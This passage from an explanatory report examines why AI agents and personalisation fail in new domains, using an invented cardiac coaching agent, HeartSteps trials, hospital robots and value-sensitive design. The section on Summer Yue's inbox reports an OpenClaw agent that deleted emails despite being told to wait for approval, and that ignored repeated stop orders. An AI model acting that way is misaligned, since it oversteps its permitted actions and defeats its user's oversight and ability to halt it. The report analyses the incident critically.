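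An agent that cautiously avoids whatever is unfamiliar will also avoid good things. The lava robot would steer clear of an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the agent would make better use of its uncertainty by asking the designer follow-up questions, and *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a procedure in which the system asks users what they prefer in the situations it is least sure about. At the clinic, the coaching agent could ask whether strain matters before it sets the first target. It would have to ask the cardiologist, because the company and the patient may not know the answer.

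Designers can also supply more evidence of what they want at the start. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes a method in which designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, and the method combines these into one reward that fits them all. This made the designers' work easier and improved the results. The method would help the coaching company only if someone there had thought to write a separate reward for heart patients.

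### The same behaviour with a different meaning

All these methods look for differences an agent can measure, but the same action can also have a different effect because the people around the agent live or work differently. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, describe a "portability trap" in research on fair machine learning. Designers fall into it when they do not understand that a solution built for one social context may mislead or do harm in another. Selbst and colleagues partly blame the culture of computer science, in which programmers learn to admire code abstract enough to use anywhere. Machine learning adds to the temptation to reuse solutions because it classifies problems by task, so a method that sorts cases into two groups seems equally applicable to predicting reoffending, loan defaults and bad employees.

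The paper's comparison of hiring with criminal justice shows that two systems could make the same proportion of each kind of error, yet one might be acceptable and the other not. When software screens job applications, wrongly letting someone through makes a little extra work for the employer at the interview, while wrongly rejecting someone ends that person's chances. In criminal justice, wrongly flagging someone as dangerous can keep them locked up. A system's effect also depends on how people use its output. A designer may guarantee that a risk score treats racial groups alike, but if judges follow the score only in some cases, the guarantee may not hold for their sentences or bail decisions.

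Engineers have methods for dealing with domain shift, a difference between the conditions a system was built on and those it now works in. Selbst and colleagues grant that these methods allow limited movement between contexts, but object that they represent context only as a change in the statistics of the inputs and the correct answers. A system may transfer poorly not only from hiring to the courts but also from one court district to another, because concerns about fairness can differ between districts. They argue from examples and do not measure how often such transfers fail. They propose including the people and institutions of a particular place in the design, and accept that this makes the product harder to sell elsewhere.

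*Robots in Organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008) used ethnographic research, the close study of people in their everyday surroundings, to compare how a hospital's medical and post-partum units received an autonomous delivery robot. Staff in the post-partum units, where mothers recover after giving birth, made the robot part of their work and social life. In the medical units, the robot disrupted the work, and staff resisted it. They had little tolerance for interruptions and felt that the robot was more of a burden than a help, and it often broke down in crowded, cluttered corridors. Mutlu and Forlizzi trace these differences to the patients, whose needs shaped each unit's workflow, goals, social relations and use of space.

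Bakadesuyo's *How do people react to a robot colleague?* describes TUG, a box-shaped robot that could use the lifts and announce its own deliveries. One worker on the post-natal ward called it "my buddy", while staff on the oncology ward found it extremely annoying. Boinot's *A robot as a co-worker?* explains that emergencies were rarer on the post-natal unit and that a maintenance worker was always there to load the linen. An announcement that helps someone waiting for a delivery is a nuisance to a nurse handling an emergency. The robot's own data might have shown the delays in busy corridors, but probably not the annoyance, since a delivery would look much the same in the data whether staff welcomed or resented it.

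This study covered one robot in one hospital, and the units differed in so many ways that it cannot establish which difference mattered most. Later evidence suggests that the difficulty persists, though little of it compares units so directly. *New colleague or gimmick hurdle?*, a review of robots in hospitals, found that in 10 of its 40 studies, people thought the robots had less impact than expected. In Tacoma, Washington, the MultiCare health system introduced 14 delivery robots in 2023 and had suspended the programme by 2025. *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed* reports that nurses found the robots annoying and in the way, but also that administrators said they made no financial sense, so the nurses' complaints may not have been the deciding factor.

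Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, connect such interruptions to the goal that designers give the system. They simulated a hospital using 33,079 recorded transport requests from the University Medical Center Freiburg. Their robots needed staff to load them, take the delivery and sometimes clean them afterwards. For each request, a dispatch program chose between a robot and a human transporter to reduce lateness, counting a late urgent delivery four times as much as any other late delivery. Although the program forecast how much staff time each robot would take up, 46% of the robot missions it ordered began when no transporter was free, compared with 18% when robots received jobs at random. Presumably the program rated robots most useful when everyone was busy, which is also when people least want to help one.

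The goal covered late deliveries but not interruptions to staff. When Siwek and Świetlicka added a rule that sent a robot only if idle workers could serve it, calls to staff fell by half. Lateness also fell slightly, mostly because the robots did fewer jobs, but average lateness was still lowest when people did all the transport. The task types and handling times were assumptions, so these figures do not describe Freiburg's real wards. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) warns that one deployment's results do not carry over to another hospital unless its workflow and resources are comparable.

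The invented coaching agent's reminders can change meaning in the same way. If the agent writes, "You can manage another 500 steps today," an office worker takes this as encouragement and ignores it when tired. A patient who received the wristband from her clinic may take the same sentence as medical advice and keep walking through chest pain. Better data on her heart might lead the agent to send a different message, but would not show how much authority she gives its messages.

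### When only the scale changes: Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, lost email to OpenClaw, the program from the gym case, in February 2026 while using it to manage her mail. The user and the task had stayed the same. This was a proper use of the program, which was advertised in the first sentence on its website as clearing your inbox (Fortune, 2026).

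Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that Yue had tried the agent on a test inbox for weeks and that it had worked. She then gave it access to her real inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete but do nothing until she agreed. It began deleting emails anyway. Willison reproduces her posts and a description of her screenshots, in which she asks the agent at 6:00 pm what it is doing and then orders it to stop three times in the next three minutes. The agent kept issuing commands to clear out old mail. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

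Yue blamed the size of the real inbox. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. According to Tom's Hardware, the window has to hold the conversation and everything else the agent handles, in this case the emails. When it fills up, the software compresses the older contents, a step called compaction, and some details are lost. Yue believed that her instruction to wait was one of them. The test inbox had been too small to trigger compaction, so she could not tell from her trial whether the agent would always wait for approval or only while the instruction remained in its window, just as the invented company could not tell from its tests whether strain mattered.

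The cause remains somewhat uncertain. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue saying she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, and may have missed one. Tom's Hardware describes a contrite later message from the agent, which gave an account of what had happened and promised to make her request a permanent rule. But a language model's account of its own past behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. Compaction does not obviously explain why the agent carried on after she ordered it to stop, since those orders were only minutes old.

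Agents are more likely to make mistakes on larger tasks, even when no instruction disappears. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy on single steps "becomes chaotic" over 20 of them. If the errors are independent, the system has an 86% chance of completing three steps without a mistake, but only a 36% chance of completing twenty. A short trial will therefore make an agent look more reliable than it is on a long job.

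Inverse reward design addresses wishes that a designer left out, so it would not have saved Yue's email. She had stated her wish, and the agent did not follow it. An instruction in the conversation is a weaker safeguard than a control that the agent cannot lose or override. If the coaching agent in the invented case ran on a language model, a cardiologist might type a patient's step limit into the chat and see the agent follow it throughout a week's trial. That trial would not show whether the agent would still follow the limit after three months of daily readings.

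## Why personalisation and tailoring fail in a new domain

A cardiologist who types a step limit into a chat is adapting an agent to one patient by hand. Many agents adapt automatically, through tailoring or personalisation. Tailoring adjusts an agent's behaviour to a person's measured traits using rules the designer wrote, such as a lower starting target for anyone over 65. Personalisation adjusts it by learning from the person's own data, which might show that one man ignores every reminder before ten in the morning.

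A clinic might expect an adaptive agent to be safer than a fixed one because it should adjust to the patients. Whether it adjusts depends on what it measures, how it uses those measurements to make decisions, and what feedback it learns from. HeartSteps, a phone app that prompts inactive people to walk, is a detailed example of all three and does much the same job as the coaching agent in the invented case.

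### How HeartSteps decides when to prompt

The first version of HeartSteps relied on tailoring. It could send a suggestion at five times of day that the user had chosen, fitted the wording to the situation, and sent nothing if the sensors showed that the person was already walking. To test whether the suggestions worked, the researchers had the app decide at random each time whether to send one. Over six weeks, this produced up to 210 random decisions for each of the 44 adults in the trial.

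A suggestion raised the number of steps in the next half-hour by 14% on average, or 35 steps on top of 253, a borderline result that could be due to chance. The increase was 66% at the start of the trial and then declined steeply. Suggestions to go for a walk raised the count by 107% initially and 24% on average, while suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect.

For the second version, Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, designed an algorithm that learns separately about each user. A wristband and phone record the person's location, the temperature, their steps over the last 30 minutes and the previous day, and how variable their steps have been at that time of day over the past week. The algorithm also keeps a running score of recent prompts, called the dosage:

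new dosage = 0.95 × old dosage (+ 1 if the app has sent anything since the last decision)

A single prompt therefore keeps half its weight for 13 or 14 decisions, or nearly three days.

At each decision time, a simple model multiplies some of these measurements by learned weights to estimate how many extra steps a prompt would bring now. A second estimate, based on the dosage, covers what the prompt would cost later by wearing out the user's patience. The weights are uncertain, so the algorithm works out how probable it is that the gain exceeds the cost, and sends the prompt with that probability:

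P(send) = P(gain now > cost later), kept between 0.1 and 0.8

The limits keep the app experimenting, however sure its estimates become. The feedback is the step count over the following 30 minutes, on a logarithmic scale. The algorithm updates the weights every night using the day's results.

On a new user's first day, the algorithm has no results from that user to learn from. Liao and colleagues therefore set its starting weights using data from 37 healthy, sedentary adults in the first trial, although the second version was for people with stage 1 hypertension, a mild form of high blood pressure. They also used the first trial to estimate how much step counts vary by chance, and the algorithm never updates that estimate.

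### How much the adaptation achieved

An algorithm that acts partly at random can appear to have learned something about a person purely by chance. Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Did we personalize?*, checked for this in a HeartSteps trial with 91 users. They simulated the trial 500 times as if prompts had no effect, reran the algorithm each time, and compared the results with the real ones. Of the 63 users with enough data, 18 showed a consistent pattern, and for 17 of those the algorithm steadily forecast that prompts would help. For 13 of the 18, chance alone would rarely have produced so strong a pattern.

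For about one user in five, the algorithm had, by this measure, detectably learned whether to prompt. For a larger share, it had learned that the benefit of a prompt depended on where the user was or how variable their steps had been. The analysis was exploratory and tested whether the algorithm had learned, not whether anyone became healthier.

The closest real counterpart to the invented clinic is VALENTINE, a trial of a phone and smartwatch programme for cardiac rehabilitation patients in Michigan. Two HeartSteps researchers worked on it, but rather than borrow an office product, the team wrote the messages for heart patients, kept the suggested activity light, and excluded anyone who could not safely exercise unsupervised. *A randomized trial of a mobile health intervention to augment cardiac rehabilitation* (Golbus, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) reports the main result for 220 patients,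 all of whom received a smartwatch and the usual rehabilitation. About half also received the app and tailored text messages. After six months, the distance patients could walk in six minutes had not improved significantly more in the group with the messages. The trial lost more patients than planned, so it may have missed a modest benefit.

Atluri, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Characteristics of Tailored Text Messages Associated With Increased Physical Activity* that, in the first 30 days, a message raised patients' step counts over the next hour by 17% among Fitbit users and 10% among Apple Watch users, though the second figure could be due to chance. The time of day, the day of the week and the use of the patient's name made no consistent difference. According to HCPLive's *Periodic Text Messages Can Improve Daily Activity During Cardiac Rehab*, the effect among Apple Watch users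 dropped to about 1% over the next three months and then recovered to 6%.

Atluri and colleagues compared tailored messages with no messages, so their results cannot show whether tailored messages work better than generic ones. But they knew the method well and designed for heart patients from the start, and they still achieved only a small gain, most of it early. A clinic that adopts an office agent unchanged has little reason to expect a larger one.

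### When the new users respond differently

An agent that learns can correct a wrong starting assumption about its users, but not immediately. Suppose the invented coaching agent starts from the company's office data, which suggest that a reminder adds 200 steps, with a standard deviation of 100. Each new reading of a reminder's effect on a patient is noisy, with a standard deviation of 500 steps. The usual Bayesian formula, the kind HeartSteps uses, weights the old estimate and the new readings according to their precision. If a patient's readings average out at zero, the agent's estimate after n readings is

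200 × 25 / (25 + n)

The office data count for as much as 25 readings from the patient, because 500² / 100² = 25. The estimate falls to 100 steps after 25 readings and to 50 after 75. At five readings a day, reaching 50 takes 15 days, during which the reminders achieve nothing. A less certain starting estimate would adapt faster, but a few unusual days could then distort it.

Something similar happened in the HeartSteps pilot. Seven of the first eight participants walked more after their decision times than in an initial week without prompts. For the eighth, the estimated benefit of a prompt fell below zero, yet the app kept sending prompts with a probability of 20 to 40%. Another participant responded very well at first, then began to tire of the prompts, but the app took about six days to cut back noticeably. Liao and colleagues began revising the algorithm because of these two cases.

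A tailored agent lacks even this slow correction. If a designer writes a rule on the assumption that people over 65 can manage 6,000 steps, the agent will apply it to every heart patient in that age group until somebody rewrites it.

### When the same signal means something else

The VALENTINE study analysed Apple Watch and Fitbit users separately because the two devices measure physical activity differently, so the same step count can mean different things on different devices. The meaning of a decision time can also change with the wearer's routine. HeartSteps has five, which roughly match the morning commute, midday, mid-afternoon, the evening commute and the hours after dinner, but the two commute times don't fit a patient on sick leave.

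Suppose the company in the invented case adds a heart-rate sensor. A rise in heart rate during a walk probably means the walk is doing an office worker some good, but in a heart patient it may be a warning. A low reading can also mislead, because many heart patients take beta blockers, drugs that keep the heart rate down even during hard exercise.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, proved a limit on how badly a rule can do after such a move. Their result covers rules that give a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a person can safely walk further today:

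target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

The source is the office, where the agent learned the rule, the target is the clinic, and each error is the share of wrong answers in that domain. The divergence measures how different the two domains are, using the rules available to the agent. Any two of those rules disagree with each other in some share of cases in each domain, and half the divergence is the largest gap between the two shares for any pair of rules. λ (lambda) is the lowest sum of office error and clinic error for any single rule.

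Suppose the coaching agent's learned rule is wrong on 8% of office days. Two rules disagree with each other on 10% of office days and 35% of clinic days, the widest gap for any pair, so half the divergence is 0.25. The rule with the lowest combined error is wrong on 5% of office days and 7% of clinic days, so λ is 0.12.

0.08 + 0.25 + 0.12 = 0.45

The agent will be wrong on at most 45% of clinic days, but the true figure could just as well be 10%. The bound also gives every mistake the same weight, although telling a fit patient to rest does far less damage than urging an unfit one on.

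The clinic could estimate the divergence by comparing its patients' readings with the office workers'. To estimate λ, which grows when a signal changes its meaning, it would also need the right answers for both groups. Suppose heart rate is the agent's only input and is raised on 40% of days in both groups. A raised rate means effort in the office but danger at the clinic. On all other days, everyone can safely walk further. The readings look identical in the two places, so the divergence is zero. But a single rule must treat a raised heart rate the same way everywhere, so it will be wrong on 40% of days in one place or the other, and λ is 0.40. A rule that always says yes is never wrong in the office, so the ceiling on its error at the clinic is 0 + 0 + 0.40. The rule reaches that ceiling even though the patients' readings look just like the office workers'.

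Telling the agent who is a patient would let one rule be right in both places, reducing λ to zero. But the office data contain no patients, so the divergence rises to its maximum, the bound guarantees nothing, and someone still has to supply the right answers for patients.

### When preferences differ between domains

One person may also want different things in different parts of life. Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *A Domain-Specific Risk-Attitude Scale*, asked American undergraduates how likely they were to take particular risks with money, health and safety, recreation, ethics and social life. Students who took risks in one domain often avoided them in another, so there was little support for a generally cautious or daring type. These differences were associated with how dangerous and how rewarding the students thought each activity was. Their attitude to perceived danger varied much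 less between domains.

That last finding suggests that some of what an agent learns may transfer, since a person's attitude to perceived risk may be fairly stable. But an agent usually observes only what people choose. In the invented case, a woman who accepted every higher target at the office might refuse them all after her heart attack. She may be as willing to take risks as before, but a brisk walk now seems far more dangerous to her. The study relied on what students said they would do, so it is better evidence that preferences vary than of how much behaviour varies.

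*What Values should an Agent Align with?* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar point about values. Someone may generally put freedom above safety but reverse the order during a pandemic. The paper calls a value context-specific if it applies within a particular context and is defined for that context. On social media, for example, privacy can mean control over who collects and passes on one's information. To find such values, small groups of people read opinions that software had selected for variety, noted the values behind them, and merged their lists. For measures against COVID-19, the lists included mental health and economic prosperity. Two policy experts and 72 crowd workers then compared the lists with a standard set of general values. The new lists were more specific to their contexts and better suited to labelling opinions, and different groups produced consistent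 lists. The study did not follow individuals from one context to another, so it shows that people need different words for their values in each context but only suggests that their priorities change.

An agent that infers values from what people write has to cope with these differences. In *Cross-Domain Classification of Moral Values*, Liscio, Dondera and colleagues (2022) tested how well software does this. They used 35,108 tweets on seven topics, including the Black Lives Matter movement, a US presidential election and Hurricane Sandy, which annotators had labelled with ten moral values or as non-moral. They treated each topic in turn as new and the other six as old, and trained the language model BERT in several ways. The scores below are averages. F1 combines the share of the software's labels that are right with the share of the true labels it finds, and 100 is perfect. Micro F1 gives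 common labels more weight, while macro F1 counts all labels equally.

| Training data | New topic, micro / macro F1 | Old topics, micro / macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (label everything non-moral) | 46.0 / 5.6 | 45.9 / 5.9 |
| Six old topics | 64.8 / 45.1 | 73.4 / 66.1 |
| New topic only | 73.1 / 46.7 | 53.3 / 30.7 |
| Old topics, then the new one | 74.2 / 54.2 | 66.2 / 54.9 |
| All seven together | 73.5 / 53.3 | 73.3 / 66.2 |

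On average, software trained on six topics did considerably better on a seventh than labelling everything non-moral, but its micro score was 8 points below that of software trained on the seventh. Software trained on a single topic fell an average of 20 points short on the other six. Variety in the training data seems to help, although the software trained on six topics also had far more tweets to learn from. On two topics, the Baltimore protests and hate speech, training on the other six gave a lower micro score than labelling everything non-moral.

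These domains are closely related. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) notes that all seven are topics within one Twitter dataset, so a move from tweets to, say, conversations with patients could produce worse results. The test also does not separate two possible causes of failure: people may care about different things in each debate, or the same word may signal different values. In the researchers' example, talk of taxes may signal authority on a libertarian blog and community on a socialist one.

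### When the feedback rewards the old goal

Learning helps only if the feedback measures what people now want. HeartSteps learns from the steps a user takes in the half-hour after it decides whether to send a prompt. This count is convenient because it is available quickly and the prompt plausibly affected it, but it can rise without lasting benefit. In VALENTINE, messages increased walking in the following hour, at least early on, but the distance patients could walk after six months did not significantly improve.

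In the invented clinic, the mismatch is worse, because extra steps harm some patients. Suppose the coaching agent learns from step counts which reminders get each patient to walk. It finds that one patient goes out, however tired she is, if the reminder comes at six in the evening and mentions her grandchildren. Measured by step count, the personalisation succeeds, but each week of data makes the agent better at pushing her past her limit. An agent that treated its stated reward as uncertain, as in inverse reward design, might hold back, but only if its data showed some sign of strain.

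This cause is easy to mistake for the others because the patient gets bad advice in every case. But an agent that merely started with the wrong estimate should improve as it collects data, whereas one with the wrong feedback stays bad or gets worse while its own scores rise. A clinic that monitors only those scores will conclude that the agent is adapting well.

### Memories in the wrong conversation

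Agents built on language models often personalise without user-specific weights. When a new request arrives, they retrieve notes from past conversations, and the model has to determine which notes are relevant to the request.

*OP-Bench* (2026) tests that judgement. Most earlier tests measured whether an agent could recall and apply what it knew about a user, which rewards it for using its memory. *OP-Bench* looks for over-personalisation, which means using personal information in ways that make a reply forced, intrusive or socially inappropriate. Its 1,700 checked cases are built from long dialogue histories and cover irrelevance, repetition and sycophancy. In the invented clinic, an agent might bring up a patient's old marathon time when she asks about her tablets, mention it again every morning, or agree that she is fit enough to run because she has always described herself as an athlete.

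Over-personalisation was widespread among the models and memory systems tested once they had a memory. The agents tended to retrieve memories the request did not call for, and then gave them too much attention. Corrections applied after the model had replied helped only a little, and often made the agents worse at using relevant memories.

The benchmark covers conversation, where using a memory in the wrong context mostly produces an awkward reply. An agent that also acts could do more damage with the same mistake. If the coaching agent has stored "likes to be pushed hard" from a patient's office days, it may use that note to choose her next target without mentioning it, so she would not know to object to it.

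### What the remedies cost

Keeping a separate profile for each domain stops behaviour learned in old domains from carrying over to new tasks, and it preserves what the agent learned before. When Liscio, Dondera and colleagues trained their software on a new topic after the old ones, its average macro score on the old topics fell from 66.1 to 54.9, a loss known as catastrophic forgetting. Training a separate copy on the new topic would have avoided this loss.

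An agent that starts with a blank profile loses whatever would have carried over from the old domain. In the same study, software that had learned the old topics needed only 10% of the new topic's tweets to match software trained on 90% of those tweets alone. Copying the old profile and adjusting it is often a good compromise, but it also copies the old assumptions, which may be dangerous for a heart patient during the first fortnight. Somebody must also notice that the domain has changed. When the office worker in the invented case keeps wearing her wristband after her heart attack, her step count falls much as it would in a lazy month.

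The most direct way to handle changed preferences is to ask people what they want. McKinlay and colleagues define value alignment as an ongoing process between people and agents, which suggests asking more than once. But each question takes some of the user's attention, and HeartSteps users quickly tired of messages. People also find it hard to reason about their values in the abstract. Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues expect a choice between landscape preservation and energy independence to be easier to make than one between security and self-direction, and more informative for a decision maker. A clinic might likewise ask a patient whether she would rather recover faster or worry less about her heart.

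What people ask for may still not help them. Earlier studies suggested that users wanted personalised messages, so VALENTINE put patients' names in about half of its activity messages, but the names had no detectable effect on steps. Settings that users can change themselves, which researchers were already recommending in the 1990s, have the same weakness, since users may not choose what helps them.

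Falling back to a default is quick and needs no data. But *Evaluating Machine Learning–Based Automated Personalized Daily Step Goals* (Zhou, Fukuoka and colleagues, 2018) cites growing evidence that fixed daily step goals, a kind of default, can discourage people, who then walk no more than before, or even less. A default also suits some groups better than others. The comparison group in that paper's trial had a fixed goal of 10,000 steps a day, while patients in VALENTINE, a relatively active group, averaged between 7,000 and 7,600 when they started. For the invented clinic, a sensible default would be each cardiologist's prescribed limit, which takes staff time to collect but does not depend on the office data.

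Relearning from new data works best when the new users differ only in how they respond, but it takes time and the agent has to experiment while it learns. HeartSteps sends a prompt at least 10% of the time even when it estimates that prompting is useless, because otherwise it could not detect that a user had changed. An unnecessary suggestion to take a walk does a healthy person very little harm, but trying out a higher target on a heart patient is a medical experiment. The clinic would have to set limits that the agent cannot explore beyond. Relearning also makes matters worse where the feedback rewards the wrong goal, so the clinic should define success before collecting any data.

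### When personalisation does transfer

HeartSteps offers some evidence that signals found useful in one group can stay useful in another. Its designers chose location and the variability of a person's steps because both had mattered in data from healthy adults. In the trial that Ghosh and colleagues analysed, the algorithm did seem to learn from both. The designers also included how much people used the app, which the first trial had not recorded, because they believed it would matter. The apparent learning from that signal was no more than chance would produce. With only three signals this pattern could be coincidence, but it fits the results for moral values, where earlier data also gave the software a better starting point.

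*Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* looks for patterns that hold in new domains by treating each of 27 users from the first HeartSteps trial as a separate domain. If the effect of a prompt depends on location in the same way for nearly all of them, that pattern is more likely to hold for the next user than one found in only a few. But all 27 were healthy adults from the same trial, so a pattern they share may still fail in people with heart disease.

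Personalisation is therefore most likely to work in a new domain when the signals keep their meaning, the person still wants the same thing, and the feedback still measures it. These conditions can hold for one part of a profile and fail for another. The office worker in the invented case who becomes a heart patient probably still dislikes reminders during meals and prefers short messages, and the agent can safely keep both preferences. It should discard her old target of 9,000 steps and its estimate of how much it can raise the target after a good week.

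## How value-sensitive design works, step by step

The company in the invented case built its coaching agent around step counts because nobody asked what an extra thousand steps might mean to someone who was ill. VSD gives designers a routine for asking such questions. They carry out conceptual, empirical and technical investigations, and repeat them when the findings of one affect the others. In their survey of VSD, Friedman and colleagues describe 14 methods for these investigations, some adapted from the social sciences and others invented by VSD researchers.

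### The three investigations

A conceptual investigation can start from a technology, a value, a group of people or a setting, whichever matters most to the project. The designers identify the people the product will affect, list the benefits and harms each group can expect, and name the values behind them. An invasion of privacy clearly involves the value of privacy, but other effects involve several values. A robot's companionship, for example, can affect its owner's psychological welfare and also raises questions of accountability and identity. The designers then write working definitions, since "privacy" may mean secrecy to one engineer and control to another. They end up with a list of stakeholders, a defined set of values and a first idea of which values may conflict.

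In an empirical investigation, the designers check these results with the people concerned, using interviews, surveys, experiments or other social science methods. VSD interviewers typically ask whether it is all right for a product to do a certain thing, and then ask why. They may also ask people to draw their idea of something. In a study of web security, one participant drew a secure connection as the encryption of information crossing the internet, and another drew a box around a safe place on the web. People rely on these ideas when they decide what to type into a website. The investigation gives the designers a corrected list of stakeholders and values, and evidence of how people weigh one value against another.

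In a technical investigation, designers study how an existing product's features help or hinder the values, or devise new features to support them. The result may be a prototype, a set of requirements or a change in the rules around the product. When VSD researchers helped a large software company build a system for sharing knowledge, some of the employees' concerns about reputation and privacy called for technical features, such as anonymous posts, while others called for management policies, such as a rule on whether contributions would count in annual performance reviews.

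VSD does not prescribe an order for its conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. Winkler and Spiekermann (2018), in *Twenty years of value sensitive design*, consider moving back and forth between them a cornerstone of the method. If a team has time for only one round, they recommend doing the conceptual work first, then the empirical, then the technical, so that designers hear from the people affected before choosing features.

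### Consent to cookies

One of the earliest complete VSD projects, from 2000 to 2002, concerned cookies, the small files that websites store on visitors' computers to recognise returning visitors. In the conceptual investigation, the researchers divided the project's central value, informed consent, into five components. Being informed requires disclosure (the person receives the relevant information) and comprehension (the person understands it). Consent requires voluntariness (nobody forces or manipulates the person), competence (the person can make the decision) and agreement (the person has a clear opportunity to say yes or no). The researchers added that asking for consent must not place an undue burden on people.

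Designers can use these components as a checklist. A browser that stores cookies without telling the user fails on disclosure. One that asks about every cookie may satisfy all five components but burden the user too much. People who are constantly interrupted may also agree without reading, as seems to have happened with Claude Code's permission prompts.

The researchers used the model to examine the leading browsers from about 1995 to 1999 and found shortcomings, even though the industry had tried to improve how browsers handled cookies. They then designed and built an add-on for the Mozilla browser that kept information about cookies within easy reach and let people manage cookies as they arrived. Winkler and Spiekermann list the project as one of the few that went through all three investigations and reported returning to earlier ones. Its empirical part relied on prototypes.

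In their 2021 report on the Lorentz workshop, Friedman and colleagues call the cookie project a proof of concept. The project showed that designers could work with values explicitly, which many people had denied. They could define a value, use the definition to criticise existing products, and then use it to guide a new one. At that stage, VSD researchers treated the finished product and the account of its design as the evidence of success. That evidence shows that the method is feasible, but not that people with the add-on made better decisions about cookies.

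### From stakeholders to requirements

The informed-consent model suits only one value, so VSD researchers also use more general tools to get from a list of people to a list of features. They start with stakeholder analysis, for which Friedman and colleagues recommend listing as many indirect stakeholders as possible, then giving priority to people the product affects strongly, especially if a moral issue is involved, and to large groups it affects somewhat. An analysis of this kind for a phone app that told passengers when their bus would arrive identified bus drivers as key indirect stakeholders. One person can belong to several groups. An urban planner who uses a simulation to evaluate a new road is a direct stakeholder, but also an indirect one if she lives beside the route. Such borderline cases often improve the analysis, because designers have to say exactly what puts someone in a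 group. Designers tend to leave some people out altogether, so the VSD lab has developed a set of stakeholder tokens, which *About VSD* describes as an aid to finding direct, indirect and excluded stakeholders and the relationships among them.

The value hierarchy, which van de Poel proposed in 2013, connects values to engineering through three levels. The top level is a value, such as safety. The middle level consists of norms, which state what people should do or what the product should achieve for the sake of that value. The bottom level consists of design requirements, which are specific enough for an engineer to build and test. Each level makes the one above it more specific and gives the reason for the one below it, so anyone who questions a requirement can trace it to the value it is meant to serve.

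Umbrello and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Designing AI for Explainability and Verifiability*, apply the hierarchy to self-driving cars, using transparency as their example. Transparency can mean that designers can tell how well the car performs, that passengers can anticipate what it will do, or that investigators can trace the decision that led to a crash. Each meaning leads to a different norm and different requirements. A log of the car's decisions would help an investigator but be of little use to a passenger. Publishing all the car's software, the most literal requirement, could let people tamper with it and make companies less willing to innovate. Greater transparency may also conflict with privacy by exposing where the passengers have been.

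The hierarchy makes a designer's reasoning visible but does not guarantee that it is correct. Bozdag and van de Poel, who applied VSD to software that filters online information, acknowledge that "usually more than one translation is possible" from a value to its norms. Two competent teams could therefore start from the same value and build different products.

Designers often have more possible features than they can use, and stakeholders disagree about them. The method of value dams and flows narrows the options in two steps. Designers first remove the dams, which are options that even a small percentage of stakeholders strongly object to. From the remaining options, they favour the flows, which a good percentage of stakeholders find appealing. Researchers used this method in a study of security for implanted heart devices, such as pacemakers. They showed patients rough models of possible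 solutions, including a bracelet printed with the device's password and a tattoo of the password visible only under ultraviolet light, and eliminated those the patients found objectionable.

The method needs a threshold for "a small percentage". Researchers have used about 7 to 10%, but Friedman and colleagues call the right figure an open research question. The right figure also depends on the size of the study. With a threshold of 8%, one strong objection can remove a feature in a group of 12, while a group of 200 requires objections from at least 16 people. A low threshold protects minorities but may leave hardly any features.

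### Software agents and user autonomy

VSD researchers applied their ideas to software agents very early. *Software Agents and User Autonomy* (Friedman and Nissenbaum, 1997) observed that researchers judged agents by criteria such as competence, correctness, efficiency, reliability and trust, and proposed user autonomy as an essential addition. An agent can be competent and reliable and still leave its user with little say in what it does. *User Autonomy* (Friedman, 1998) reports on a workshop that built on this work, and defines autonomy as the ability to act on one's own decisions, guided by one's own reasons, desires and goals.

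The framework covers four aspects of a system that can support or undermine autonomy:

- **Capability.** The system must let users do what they want to do. An American company designed a workstation for video calls without a simple switch to turn off the microphone, so users could not easily get a moment's privacy.
- **Complexity.** A function is of no practical use if people cannot manage it, for example because it requires a long sequence of key presses. Some training is reasonable, but how much depends on the product. People will accept more for engineering software than for email.
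- **Knowledge.** Users sometimes need to know how the system works. The workshop's example was an agent that filters email or news. It may give very good results while hiding why it deleted one message or passed over one story, so its user cannot check whether its rules match the user's own goals.
- **Misrepresentation.** False or inaccurate information about a product, including the text on its package, gives people wrong expectations of what it can do for them.

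The invented coaching agent has a weakness in each respect. It lacks a capability, because a worker can pause it but cannot set an upper limit on the target. If the company adds a limit but places it six menus deep, the problem becomes complexity. The agent raises the target after a good week without explaining why, so a patient at the clinic does not know that her own effort caused the increase. The brochure that promises "healthier hearts" misrepresents a product tested only on healthy staff.

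Two of the workshop's recommendations apply directly when a system moves to a new domain. First, designers should state their assumptions about the user and the setting, because these will often differ from the user's reality. People who can see the assumptions can use the product more judiciously. Second, designers should make systems easy to adjust and extend, since no designer knows the users perfectly. The workshop called this "tailorability", but here users, rather than the designer's rules, adapt the system.

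A list of assumptions for the coaching agent might read: "The user is fit for unsupervised exercise. A good week means the user is ready for more. The user will ignore a reminder when unwell." A cardiac nurse would probably object to the first assumption, but the list might reach the clinic's purchasing department instead of her. An adjustable limit would help only a clinic that knew it needed one, so the list and the limit work best together.

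The participants also recognised that designers must sometimes limit autonomy, for instance to protect people who mean well but have poor judgement. One participant had developed training software for the US Navy that let students find their own way to start a steam plant. Students who worked through the possibilities understood the plant well, but the Navy wanted one standard procedure, partly because people under stress are more likely to complete a fixed procedure. Similarly, a heart patient should be able to lower her step target whenever she likes, but it may be wise to require her cardiologist's consent before she can raise the limit. The workshop based its advice on cases that a few researchers and developers had collected, and did not test whether following the advice changed what users could do.

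### The coaching agent from start to finish

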